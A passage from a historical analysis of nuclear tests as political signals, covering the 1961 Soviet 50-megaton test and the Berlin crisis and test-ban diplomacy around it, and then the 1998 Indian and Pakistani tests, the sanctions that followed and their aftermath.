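The United States government replied that nobody needed to explode 50 megatons to develop a 100-megaton bomb, so the test could serve only "some unconfessed political purpose". On 18 October Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy that a test of no more than 10 megatons would be enough to make an American 100-megaton bomb reliable. The Soviet designers had skipped much of the mathematics, so they may have needed a more realistic test than the Americans did. Even so, it is hard to explain 50 megatons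 by engineering alone, particularly as Sakharov wanted to set a record.

The lower yield made the test less harmful, but Moscow got little credit for this. Western governments did not yet know that the bomb was unusually clean, and they condemned it for its fallout as if it were an ordinary hydrogen bomb of the same size.

### How damage grows with yield

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance. The distance R at which the blast does a given amount of damage therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield Y, and the damaged area A with the square of that distance:

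R ∝ Y^(1/3) and A ∝ Y^(2/3)

Multiplying a bomb's yield by ten multiplies its damage radius by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, and the damaged area by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. In Wellerstein's example, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. He calls the larger bomb "only a little more than twice as damaging", which is true of the radius, but area matters more on the ground, and the larger bomb damages about 4.6 times as much area.

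The weight of a bomb grows nearly in proportion to its yield, although a better design can save some of it. A bomber that carries one 100-megaton bomb could thus carry roughly ten of 10 megatons instead. Starting from Wellerstein's 9.4 miles, and assuming that the damaged areas do not overlap, the same 100 megatons can do very different amounts of damage:

| How 100 megatons are divided | Radius of medium damage per bomb (miles) | Area per bomb (square miles) | Total area (square miles) |
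|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bomb of 100 megatons | 20.3 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| 2 bombs of 50 megatons | 16.1 | 810 | 1,620 |
| 10 bombs of 10 megatons | 9.4 | 280 | 2,780 |
| 100 bombs of 1 megaton | 4.4 | 60 | 5,980 |

Dividing a fixed yield equally among n bombs multiplies the area damaged by blast by the cube root of n. Smaller bombs can also go to separate targets, and an enemy has to stop all of them. The advantage of dividing the yield is smaller for heat, which reaches further than blast as yields rise. A single enormous explosion may also destroy deeply buried bunkers that many smaller ones cannot.

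The Soviet bomb was especially awkward to use. It weighed about 27 tonnes, close to the most that the Tu-95 bomber could lift and two and a half times its normal load. It did not fit inside the aircraft, so technicians removed the bomb-bay doors and cut away part of the fuselage. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a Tu-95 carrying it probably could not have reached even Chicago, and the slow, propeller-driven aircraft would have spent eight hours over Canada and the United States, where fighters could shoot it down. Only New York, Chicago and Los Angeles were big enough to need such a bomb. Fallout from using it in Western Europe could have reached the Soviet Union's own allies.

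American officials were less sure of this at the time. Seaborg told Kennedy that his commission had no reason to doubt that the Soviet Union could deliver such a bomb to American targets. The CIA concluded only later that Moscow would not build many such bombs or put them on missiles.

A bigger bomb increases D, the harm threatened in the condition for a successful threat. But the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range in 1955, and one megaton is enough to destroy most cities. The Americans had most reason to doubt that the Soviet Union could get many bombs across the ocean, and testing a bomb that its largest aircraft could barely carry did nothing to reduce that doubt.

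Khrushchev offered better evidence in the same speech, just before he turned to the bomb. He said that Soviet rockets had flown more than 12,000 kilometres and landed on target, and that published measurements from American ships in the area agreed with his. Such tests showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States, but not how many the Soviet Union had.

### Berlin and the balance of forces

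Khrushchev dropped his deadline for Berlin in the same speech in which he announced the bomb. The two passages are twelve pages apart in the official English edition, *Communism—Peace and Happiness for the Peoples* (Khrushchov, 1963). He said that if the Western powers showed "readiness to settle the German problem", he would not insist on signing a peace treaty by 31 December 1961. He explained that his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had talked with American and British leaders and had the impression that they wanted a solution acceptable to both sides. He still insisted that the treaty "must and will be signed", with the West or without it.

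The Western powers had not agreed to leave Berlin or to give up their access to it. Even if Khrushchev's threats had brought them to the table, so that he no longer needed a deadline, their agreement to talk was a small concession. In London, The Spectator's *The Other Conference* (1961) took the speech as a sign that Western firmness was working. Khrushchev also had less need to hurry by then, because in August East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall, which closed the border inside the city. The 50-megaton explosion came 13 days after the speech, so it cannot have produced any Western willingness to talk that Khrushchev was already reporting.

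Khrushchev may have announced the bomb to make his retreat on Berlin look less like one, especially to the party audience. But he introduced the bomb by saying that he had already strayed from his prepared text, which suggests that he had not planned the two announcements as a pair. He also does not seem to have been in political trouble at home. According to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, he had neutralised his would-be opponents and was in a joking, self-satisfied mood.

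He also wanted the Americans to treat the Soviet Union as at least an equal. In the speech he claimed that the communist side was now stronger, and added that if the two sides were equal, as he said Kennedy had recently admitted, the West was unwise to threaten war.

Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, gave a very different account of the balance to businessmen in Virginia. In the excerpts printed by Time, he said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union with mid-air refuelling, and tens of thousands of vehicles of all kinds for delivering nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. An enemy who provoked such a reply would be committing "an act of self-destruction". Kennedy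 and the State Department had approved the text.

Many Americans still believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Gilpatric later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had found early in 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. McNamara told reporters, which embarrassed the White House, and officials then released the news gradually until the October speech. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), Gilpatric confirmed that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow over access to Berlin.

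Gilpatric's speech was therefore not simply a reply to the bomb, and it came too late to explain why Khrushchev had dropped his deadline. But it showed him that Washington knew how weak his position was. A single record-breaking bomb would not change an estimate based on numbers of bombers and missiles. Gilpatric could make his point without an explosion because the Soviet government could check much of what he said against its own intelligence.

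*Tsar of All Bomb(a)s*, published by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, suggests that one might read the bomb's history as "a testament to the potency of nuclear explosions as political signals". That is fair if potency means getting attention, which the test certainly did, but the record of 1961 contains no Western concession that the explosion can explain.

The Soviet Union made its assurances harder to believe by breaking the moratorium and carrying out the test. At the UN General Assembly, the American delegate, Adlai Stevenson, called the explosion the culmination of a series that had broken the moratorium and given the signal for a new arms race. He was hardly impartial, but other countries drew practical conclusions. Spain's delegate told the assembly's First Committee that his country would not support another moratorium without guarantees, since Moscow had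 prepared its tests in secret during the last one. On 8 November the assembly voted 71 to 11 for a test ban under effective international control (UN General Assembly, *The urgent need for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons tests*, 1961). The Western powers had been demanding such control in Geneva.

### The American answer

The Kennedy administration was dismissive in public. It denounced "atomic blackmail" before the new Soviet tests began. After the 50-megaton explosion, it said there was "no mystery about producing a 50-megaton bomb" and that the United States had decided years earlier that it did not need one. A few days before the test, a congressman had revealed that a single American B-52 bomber could carry two bombs of about 25 megatons each.

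The United States also resumed testing, starting in mid-September 1961 with small underground explosions in Nevada, which were all it had ready. White House officials feared that these would look weak beside the Soviet tests, but Seaborg persuaded Kennedy not to rush into bigger ones. The administration then presented the lack of fallout from its tests as an advantage.

Operation Dominic followed in the Pacific between April and October 1962, with more than 30 explosions. The series included explosions in space and the first complete test of a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Only one explosion came near 10 megatons, and the series totaled about 40 megatons, less than the single Soviet bomb.

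Dominic was a response to the end of the moratorium more than to the giant bomb. In *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy, October 9*, written eight days before Khrushchev's speech to the congress, Gilpatric urged the president to prepare for atmospheric tests. He wanted to know how well American missiles and their launch sites would survive a nuclear attack, and how to get warheads past enemy defences. American weapons scientists would have wanted such data even if the largest Soviet test had been a tenth of the size.

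The bomb's effect is easier to see in secret American studies. Soon after Khrushchev first spoke of 100 megatons, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission asked the weapons laboratories what an American version would require. Seaborg's memorandum of 18 October described a bomb of about 30,000 pounds, which the laboratories could have ready within a year if the president gave it the highest priority. Some of the American interest predated Khrushchev's remarks. In 1957 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, had made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority, and a government review had advised against it, largely because of the bad publicity.

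Scientists at the Livermore laboratory wrote that the Soviet tests had "reawakened interest" in very large explosions, and proposed looking again at weapons of 50 to 1,000 megatons. Early in 1962 a colleague at the Sandia laboratory said that the military would feel better with a few such bombs "even though no known targets justify such weapons". Three of the Dominic explosions tested Ripple, a new design expected to give a very high yield for its weight, though the one on 2 October failed, according to notes to *Monday, September 10, 1962*, a record from Kennedy's presidency.

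In March 1963 McNamara, with the agreement of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry and that the laboratories could develop without more tests. Seaborg replied that this would be a 35,000-pound bomb with a yield of about 50 megatons, possibly 65, and that the first one would not be ready before 1966. The administration had been saying publicly that such bombs were pointless, and William Foster, who ran the government's disarmament agency, warned that news of the studies would weaken his position in negotiations.

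The United States never built its own 50-megaton bomb, and its counter-buildup in this class of weapon was limited to studies, trial designs and oversized casings. But officials who dismissed the Soviet bomb in public were impressed enough to consider copying it. They also had a military reason, because the Defense Department privately believed that very large bombs were "significantly superior" against deeply buried targets. Khrushchev had wanted to make the Americans more cautious, and making their generals want a bomb of the same size did not serve that aim.

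### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground. Some Soviet weapon designers later claimed that their bomb, the largest ever tested, had brought about the treaty. Sakharov had hoped the test would help end atmospheric testing.

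Wellerstein finds the claim partly true. Radioactive fallout had been less of an issue while nobody was testing, but the return of testing in 1961, and the obsession with huge yields, put it back at the centre of public debate. ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, likewise lists the 50-megaton explosion among the tests that increased concern before the treaty. But fear of fallout had already spread around the world after a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954.

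Wellerstein argues against the claim, saying that interest in giant bombs nearly obstructed the treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission advised that the United States could have superbombs or the treaty but not both, because nobody could contain such an explosion underground. The fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about three miles, while the deepest mine in the world is two and a half miles deep. Five months before the signing, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs were still leaning towards the bombs. McNamara later told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in very high yields, and the military accepted the treaty with some reluctance.

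The timing also counts against the claim. Neither side stopped testing after the explosion, and between them they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union continued high-yield tests for another year, which left Sakharov despondent.

Khrushchev also had earlier chances to agree to a limited ban. In April 1959 he turned down Eisenhower's offer of a ban on atmospheric tests in favour of a ban on all tests. Late in 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet bloc cast all ten votes against a UN paragraph that recommended stopping tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water if the powers could not agree on a full ban. Moscow may have objected more to the paragraph's call for an international commission to identify underground explosions than to the limited ban. But Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban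 out of hand until the late spring of 1963, about a year and a half after the 50-megaton test.

They give other reasons for his change of mind and Kennedy's interest. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries, above all China, from getting the bomb, and Moscow was worried about West Germany. Secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 then improved relations enough for serious talks.

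According to a government history in the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), the obstacle to a full ban in 1963 was that the two sides still could not agree on how to police underground tests. American officials believed that seismic signals alone could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted a limited number of inspections on Soviet soil each year. The Soviet Union said each country's own instruments were enough. A treaty that left out underground tests avoided this dispute.

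The Tsar Bomba probably made the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty more popular but did little to bring it about. Khrushchev did not demand a limited ban when he exploded the bomb, and he refused one for many months afterwards, so the treaty was not a concession he had forced from the West.

The United States planned to be able to test a device of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days in case Moscow broke this agreement as it had broken the moratorium. For about a decade, it also kept two types of enormous bomb casing for training exercises. The Soviet Union kept to the treaty. In 1976 the Sandia laboratory gave the transporter for one of the casings to NASA, which used it to load parachute test vehicles for the Space Shuttle.

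## India and Pakistan in May 1998

On 11 and 13 May 1998, India exploded five nuclear devices in the Rajasthan desert. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May, and said it had exploded six devices. No government had tested since the General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty in 1996, and both countries expected punishment. The United States sanctioned both under the same law, but ten years later India had a nuclear trade agreement with Washington and Pakistan did not. This difference makes it hard to credit India's gains to the tests alone.

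### Why India tested

India's first nuclear explosion, on 18 May 1974, was a single plutonium device at the same desert site, Pokhran. The government called the test peaceful. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear sales. Pakistan had started its own bomb programme two years earlier and treated it as more urgent after the test.

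After its first nuclear test in 1974, India did not test again for 24 years. The Congressional Research Service's 1998 report *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* traces India's interest in the bomb mainly to China, which defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. It finds little urgency in Delhi before the mid-1990s.

The urgency came partly from treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In a statement to Parliament after the 1998 tests, the Indian government complained that the extension perpetuated the five powers' arsenals. The drafters of the next treaty, the test ban, made India's ratification a condition of entry into force. India blocked the draft in Geneva in August 1996, but a month later only Libya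 and Bhutan joined it in voting against the treaty at the General Assembly, as Rabinowitz recounts. An Indian government that intended to test could expect a greater penalty the longer it waited.

India nearly tested in late 1995. American intelligence noticed the preparations, the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, organised an international campaign against them, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao did not go ahead. The next government that tried to test had learned from this and hid its preparations.

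Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government took office in India in March 1998. His Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had promised in its election manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. His previous government, in 1996, had lasted 13 days, and he now led a shaky coalition of 13 parties. Polls showed that a solid majority of Indians favoured testing. Many analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service therefore thought domestic politics was a more likely reason for the timing than the foreign threats the government described.

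On 6 April Pakistan test-fired the Ghauri, a missile with a claimed range of 1,500 kilometres, which gave the BJP a foreign threat to point to. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, said China had supplied the technology, although outside experts mostly traced the missile to North Korea. The launch may have hastened India's nuclear tests, but it cannot explain why the BJP wanted them, since the party's manifesto came first. India's scientists had also been ready to test for years.

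### An explanation for Washington

India gave no warning of its tests. Karl Inderfurth, the State Department's senior official for South Asia, told ADST that he heard the news from CNN during a staff meeting. He had visited Delhi a few weeks earlier and left with what he took to be assurances of restraint.

India attached no demand to the tests either. Its only detailed statement of purpose at the time was a letter from Vajpayee to President Clinton. Vajpayee wrote that India had "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders", which had attacked it in 1962 and had helped another of India's neighbours get the bomb. He accused that neighbour of sponsoring terrorism in Punjab and Kashmir. He did not name China or Pakistan, but the descriptions fit no other countries.

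Frontline, an Indian magazine, reported that Vajpayee was believed to have sent the same letter to four other heads of government, and that official briefings in India had avoided naming the threat. Someone in Washington then leaked the letter to the *New York Times*. A fierce exchange with Beijing followed, and Outlook India's *Rogue Letter* describes the Indian government as furious with the Americans for the leak. Delhi had apparently wanted to tell the United States that China was the threat without saying so to China. After Pakistan tested, Vajpayee changed his explanation and said that Pakistan had forced India to adopt nuclear deterrence.

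Jaswant Singh, whom Vajpayee sent to Washington in June, gave a broader reason. He told journalists that countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok had some form of nuclear protection, while South Asia and Africa had none. Dean Rust, who handled the sanctions at the State Department, did not believe the China argument and told ADST that the tests were "all about prestige". India may have been seeking both security and prestige. Neither motive involved compellence, because India had not asked China or Pakistan to do anything.

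### The disputed hydrogen bomb

India said that one of the three devices it tested on 11 May was a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb with a yield of 43 kilotons. The second was a fission bomb of 12 kilotons, and the third was a small device of 0.2 kilotons. India tested two more small devices on 13 May. Indian scientists had prepared another device for that day, but the government cancelled the test, largely for political reasons, and had the device taken out of the ground.

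Seismologists abroad estimated the yields for both countries at a fraction of the official figures, and they found no clear signal from the tests on 13 May.

| Date | Country | Official yield (kilotons) | Typical outside estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | India, three devices | 55 | 9–16 |
| 13 May | India, two devices | 0.7 | no clear signal |
| 28 May | Pakistan, five devices claimed | about 40 | 9–12 |
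| 30 May | Pakistan, one device | 12–18 | 4–6 |

Part of the gap between India's claimed yield for 11 May and outside estimates depends on which magnitude-yield formula suits the rock at Pokhran, and India's scientists have defended their figure on that ground. But if the outside estimates are right and the fission bomb yielded its full 12 kilotons, the hydrogen bomb yielded at most about 4 kilotons, a tenth of what India claimed.

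Indians also disagreed about the largest device. P.K. Iyengar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told Reuters the day after the first tests that it "was not a full hydrogen bomb" and had drawn most of its energy from fission. The serving chairman, R. Chidambaram, insisted that it had a true second stage, in which fusion takes place. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the tests for the defence ministry's research organisation, said publicly that the device had fallen well short of expectations, but other officials contradicted him.

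The seismologists' findings matter more for China than for Pakistan. Few people disputed that India had a 12-kiloton bomb, which is nearly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so Pakistan had as much reason for fear as before. China's estimate of the threat depends more on whether India can build a larger warhead. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 1998 that India's Agni missile, with a planned range of 2,500 kilometres, made little strategic sense without a high-yield warhead. India's scientists have said they can build one of 200 kilotons. Since the area damaged by blast grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, such a warhead would devastate about 6.5 times as much ground as a 12-kiloton one. A Chinese planner who believes the seismologists would not count that larger area when estimating the harm India could do.

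A nuclear test can leave a country worse off than not testing if others doubt the result. Before May 1998 foreign governments knew that India had able physicists but could only guess at what they might build. Afterwards those governments had a measurement that was disappointing. India could have resolved the doubt only by testing again, but it had already declared a moratorium to limit the damage from the first round. The doubt also gave Indian opponents of the test ban a technical reason for not signing it.

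India's weapons programme may have needed more tests for technical reasons. The five established nuclear powers usually needed several tests to turn one design into a usable weapon. But India fired five devices in three days, too quickly to use the results of one in designing the next. If the tests had served only a technical purpose, India would probably have spread them out, although its leaders may have thought they would get only one chance to test.

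### Pakistan's seventeen days

Pakistan had been able to build a bomb since the 1980s. After India's nuclear tests on 11 May, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had to decide whether to prove it by testing one, and the United States spent the next 17 days trying to persuade him not to.

Accounts conflict on when Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, decided to test. He was in Kazakhstan when India tested, and The Express Tribune's *Youm-e-Takbeer, and a revelation* (2010) reports his later boast that he gave the go-ahead from there. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, General Jehangir Karamat, then army chief, has said that Sharif telephoned from Almaty and told him to start preparing. Karamat said he advised Sharif to come home before deciding anything.

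On 15 May Sharif met an American delegation led by Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan in 'No Haste' to Test Bomb, U.S. Told* (1998) quoted him as saying before the meeting, "We are in no haste to test the bomb." Within days his foreign minister, Gohar Ayub Khan, told reporters that the cabinet had already decided and that it was "a matter of when, not if", The Independent reported. Sharif had probably ordered preparations early and kept the final choice open. Talbott found him nearly paralysed by exhaustion and fear, and thought Sharif would not have tested if the decision had been his alone.

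The American offer grew as the days passed. Inderfurth, who travelled with Talbott, told ADST that its main parts were new economic aid, renewed military ties, and an end to the sanctions that the Pressler Amendment had triggered in 1990, when Washington could no longer certify that Pakistan had no bomb. The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), based on Talbott's declassified papers, adds an invitation to Washington. Clinton telephoned Sharif five times, once with the British prime minister, Tony Blair.

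The discussions also covered American F-16s that Pakistan had paid for but not received because of the 1990 cutoff. Pakistan had not got all its money back. *US ready to deliver F-16s to Pakistan?* (Dewitte, 1998) relayed an NBC report that Clinton was considering delivering the planes one or two at a time, so that he could stop if Pakistan tested. This schedule would have protected the United States against a broken promise but given Pakistan no similar protection.

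Sharif has often said that Clinton offered him $5 billion. Shamshad Ahmad, his foreign secretary in 1998, denies this, saying in Kashmir Times' *Trump’s Boast Rekindles Kargil’s Buried Secret* that Clinton only hinted at economic aid and that "no cheque was ever on the table". Neither Inderfurth nor Thomas Simons, the ambassador who delivered the final package, gives a dollar figure. Naeem Salik, a retired brigadier who later worked on arms control for the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, dismissed the offer as "peanuts", but Karamat told Simons that he had called it very substantial in front of the prime minister. The $5 billion figure rests on the word of Sharif, who benefits from being seen to have refused a large sum.

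American officials in Washington did not hand over the final version until the night of 27 May. Simons took a copy to the prime minister's residence the next morning and waited outside while someone carried it in to the leadership, who were already meeting. He thinks they had probably decided by then. He dates the turning point to a meeting in Lahore on 21 May, where Majid Nizami, a nationalist newspaper owner, screamed at Sharif that if he did not explode the bomb, "we're going to explode you."

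Sharif gave Talbott much the same reason. When the two were alone in Islamabad, Sharif read a note from Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, put his head in his hands and asked, "How can I take your advice if I'm out of office?" Salahuddin's *Through the Looking Glass* quotes the scene from Talbott's memoir, along with Sharif's warning that Talbott would next be dealing with a fundamentalist. Sharif had an obvious interest in frightening the Americans into a better offer, but Simons, who knew Pakistani politics well, thought Sharif was probably right that his own elites would have thrown him out.

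Sartaj Aziz, then finance minister, told Dawn that he had wanted a "security umbrella", a promise of protection, as well as the money. He said Pakistan had no option but to test when the United States would not give one. Salik instead remembers Aziz as the most prominent cabinet opponent of testing, because of what it would do to the economy. Sharif also told Talbott, according to Chaulia, another reviewer of the memoir, that he could resist the pressure if India allowed a vote on the future of Kashmir, which both countries claim, but Washington could not deliver one.

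India made it harder for Pakistan to refrain from testing. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998), Clinton told President Yeltsin of Russia on 21 May that he had so far held Pakistan back, but that for two days the Indians had been stepping up "their warlike talk on Kashmir". He asked Yeltsin to call Vajpayee, and Yeltsin promised to do so at once. Talbott's team told the Pakistanis it suspected that India wanted them to test so that both countries would face sanctions.

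Pakistan had reason to doubt that the United States would deliver even a generous package. It had paid for American aircraft and received neither the planes nor a full refund, which Clinton later told Sharif had been wrong. Much of the new offer also depended on Congress. Sharif would have had to give up the test immediately, and would probably have lost his job, for benefits that a later vote could cancel.

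Pakistan tested on 28 May in the Chagai district of Baluchistan and again two days later in the desert at Kharan. It now claimed to have fired six devices, the same number as India, counting India's 1974 explosion. "We have settled the account of the nuclear blasts by India," Sharif told the nation. The Congressional Research Service judged that the devices were simple fission bombs, apparently built to a design that China had reportedly supplied at least a decade earlier. It also judged that Pakistan fired them more to demonstrate a capability than to develop one. India's tests had therefore led to a counter-buildup by Pakistan within 17 days, although Indian officials had claimed to worry more about China.

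### The punishment

The United States imposed sanctions under the Glenn Amendment, a 1977 law that Congress had since tightened. It required the president to punish any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device, and in 1998 it did not let him waive the penalties. Clinton imposed the sanctions on India on 13 May and later invoked the law against Pakistan in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting the Detonation of a Nuclear Device* (Clinton, 1998).

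The law ended American development aid, arms sales and military financing. It also cut off government credit and guarantees, stopped American banks from lending to the two governments, restricted exports of some technology, and required the United States to oppose loans from international lenders such as the World Bank.

The automatic sanctions made the American threat credible before a test but left Clinton little to bargain with afterwards. He could not offer to lift them in return for good behaviour until Congress changed the law.

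Japan, the largest donor to both India and Pakistan, suspended loans to India reportedly worth nearly $1 billion, along with $26 million in grants. Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark also took measures of varying severity. With European and Japanese support, the United States got the World Bank to postpone $865 million in loans to India, though loans for basic needs such as health continued.

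On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded that India and Pakistan conduct no more, but imposed no sanctions. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, stop making fissile material, and join the NPT and the CTBT. It also urged them to address the causes of their tension, including Kashmir, a passage that Pakistan welcomed and India resented.

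India could absorb the loss. Investors lost confidence and the rupee fell, partly because of the financial crisis then spreading across Asia. But in August a state bank raised about $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, more than the suspended Japanese and World Bank loans combined.

Pakistan did far worse than India, and its own government caused some of the damage. On 28 May, fearing that people would rush to withdraw their dollars, it declared a state of emergency and froze private foreign-currency accounts holding about $11 billion. The state had already spent most of those dollars. Depositors could withdraw their money only in rupees, at an official rate, and many Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home through the banks. The country had $32 billion in foreign debt, and its reserves fell from little more than $1 billion in May to less than $500 million by the autumn.

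Sharif went to the White House on 2 December 1998 to ask for help. His finance minister, Ishaq Dar, said that the sanctions had cut GDP by 3 percent and would cut it by another 2 percent in 1999 and 1 percent in 2000, a total of about $12 billion, and that debt service took almost 60 percent of the budget. Because Pakistan was seeking help, Dar may have had reason to overstate the damage, and he also blamed the Asian crisis. Even so, the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1998) shows how desperate Sharif was. When Clinton warned him privately against nuclear dealings with North Korea, Sharif pleaded a "great financial bind" and, by Clinton's account, said in effect, "I need to be bribed by someone."

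At the same meeting Sharif tried to use the tests to get Clinton involved in the Kashmir dispute. He argued that Resolution 1172 gave Clinton a legal basis for taking it up and asked him to appoint a special envoy. Clinton replied that his involvement would give India an excuse not to negotiate. The tests had drawn attention to Kashmir, but they had not brought a mediator or changed India's position.

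### How the sanctions ended

The sanctions began to weaken about nine weeks after the first Indian test, and American farmers benefited first.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempts the financing of food and farm exports for a year |
| 21 July 1998 | Washington says it will not block International Monetary Fund loans to Pakistan |
| 21 October 1998 | The Brownback Amendment lets the president waive some sanctions for a year |
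| 7 November 1998 | Clinton restores export credit, investment insurance, bank lending and military training for both |
| October 1999 | Congress gives the president lasting power to waive the rest |
| 22 September 2001 | President Bush lifts the remaining test-related sanctions on both |

Rust recalled that the Commerce Department argued that neither country would give up its weapons and that sanctions would only make American firms lose orders to foreign ones. Members of Congress with ties to India pressed for relief, and after about six months, Rust said, the anger over the tests faded. Pakistan got relief more because of fear that it would default on its debts. Clinton told Sharif that he had lifted some sanctions because he knew the law would hurt Pakistan more than India.

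In return, the two governments mostly made promises. Each declared a moratorium on testing, and both agreed to join talks on ending the production of fissile material. In September 1998 both told the General Assembly that they intended to sign the CTBT within a year, though Sharif added that he expected the sanctions to be lifted, and neither country signed. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, which the Arms Control Association says undercut Clinton's effort to turn the spoken commitments into formal ones. The same reviewer writes that India had correctly expected the sanctions not to last.

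Bush issued the final waiver for reasons unrelated to nuclear policy. He needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and did not want to treat India worse. By then Pakistan had been under the 1998 sanctions for more than three years, in addition to those in force since 1990, and could not have foreseen how they would end.

### What India gained

Between June 1998 and September 2000, Talbott and Jaswant Singh met 14 times in seven countries. The United States wanted India to meet four "benchmarks": sign the test ban, stop making fissile material, limit its missiles and nuclear aircraft, and tighten export controls. It dropped two harder demands, early NPT membership and a ban on missile flight tests, after three meetings.

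India did not fully accept any of the three benchmarks that would have constrained its arsenal. By December 1998 Talbott was warning Singh not to assume that Indian patience would bring more American concessions, but that assumption turned out to be largely correct. Washington Monthly quotes Talbott as saying that "Jaswant Singh came closer to achieving his objective than I did to achieving mine."

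In March 2000 Clinton became the first American president to visit India in 22 years. The visit is often described as a reward for the tests, and Inderfurth's account gives this view some support. He told ADST that the talks with India were the first in which Washington had committed itself to such a comprehensive discussion, and that it should have held them earlier.

But Clinton had been trying to improve relations since 1994, when he sent Talbott to Delhi, and had begun a "strategic dialogue" with both countries in late 1997. According to Talbott's memoir, as Salahuddin retells it, Clinton met India's prime minister in New York that year and asked for books to read before a trip he hoped to make in 1998. The tests therefore delayed the visit by about two years. Clinton also used the visit as leverage, telling India through Talbott that it depended on nuclear restraint, but he went anyway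 once the Senate vote had left him with little to gain by waiting.

India's larger gain came in July 2005, when President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would open civilian nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and keep its moratorium on testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, exempted India from its rules in September 2008, and Congress approved the agreement the next month. India could then import uranium for its power reactors, which left more of its own uranium available for weapons.

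After the 1998 tests, India could negotiate over which of its reactors served its weapons programme. A government can hardly do that while it refuses to say whether it has nuclear weapons. American officials also gradually accepted that India's arsenal would stay.

Pakistan was just as open about its arsenal, but when it asked for a nuclear agreement like India's, Washington refused, citing among other things the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India had a better export record and a larger market, with about a billion people and an economy growing at around 8 percent a year. It was also more useful to the Bush administration, which was looking for a partner that could balance a rising China. In March 2005 administration officials said openly that they wanted to help India become a major world power. India's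 1974 test, carried out when the country was poor and close to Moscow, had led to three decades of exclusion from nuclear trade. India's strategic and commercial importance explains the change in American policy much better than its nuclear tests do.

The agreement has also given India more to lose by testing again, even to settle the argument about its hydrogen bomb. Under American law, an Indian nuclear explosion would normally end cooperation and allow Washington to demand its equipment and fuel back.

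### Kargil

Pakistan's army tried to take territory within a year of the tests. In the winter of 1998–99 its soldiers, disguised as Kashmiri militants, crossed the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil that Indian troops had left for the season. From there they could fire on the road that supplied Indian forces further north. In February, while the operation was under way, Vajpayee travelled to Lahore and signed a declaration with Sharif on reducing the danger of nuclear war. "We violated that agreement," Sharif said many years later, as reported by Greater Kashmir.

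Simons connects both events to the bomb, which he says first gave the two governments "the courage to negotiate" and then gave Pakistan "the courage to be stupid". The second claim is plausible but hard to prove. Pakistan had possessed a bomb for years, and Benazir Bhutto, Sharif's predecessor, later said that the army had shown her a similar plan when she was in office and that she had rejected it.

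From May 1999, India used aircraft and heavy artillery to retake the mountain positions, but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control. By early July, Pakistan was losing and had almost no foreign support. Sharif flew to Washington, where Clinton told him to withdraw unconditionally. In return, Clinton promised only to take a personal interest in relations between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's troops pulled back, and in October the army overthrew Sharif.

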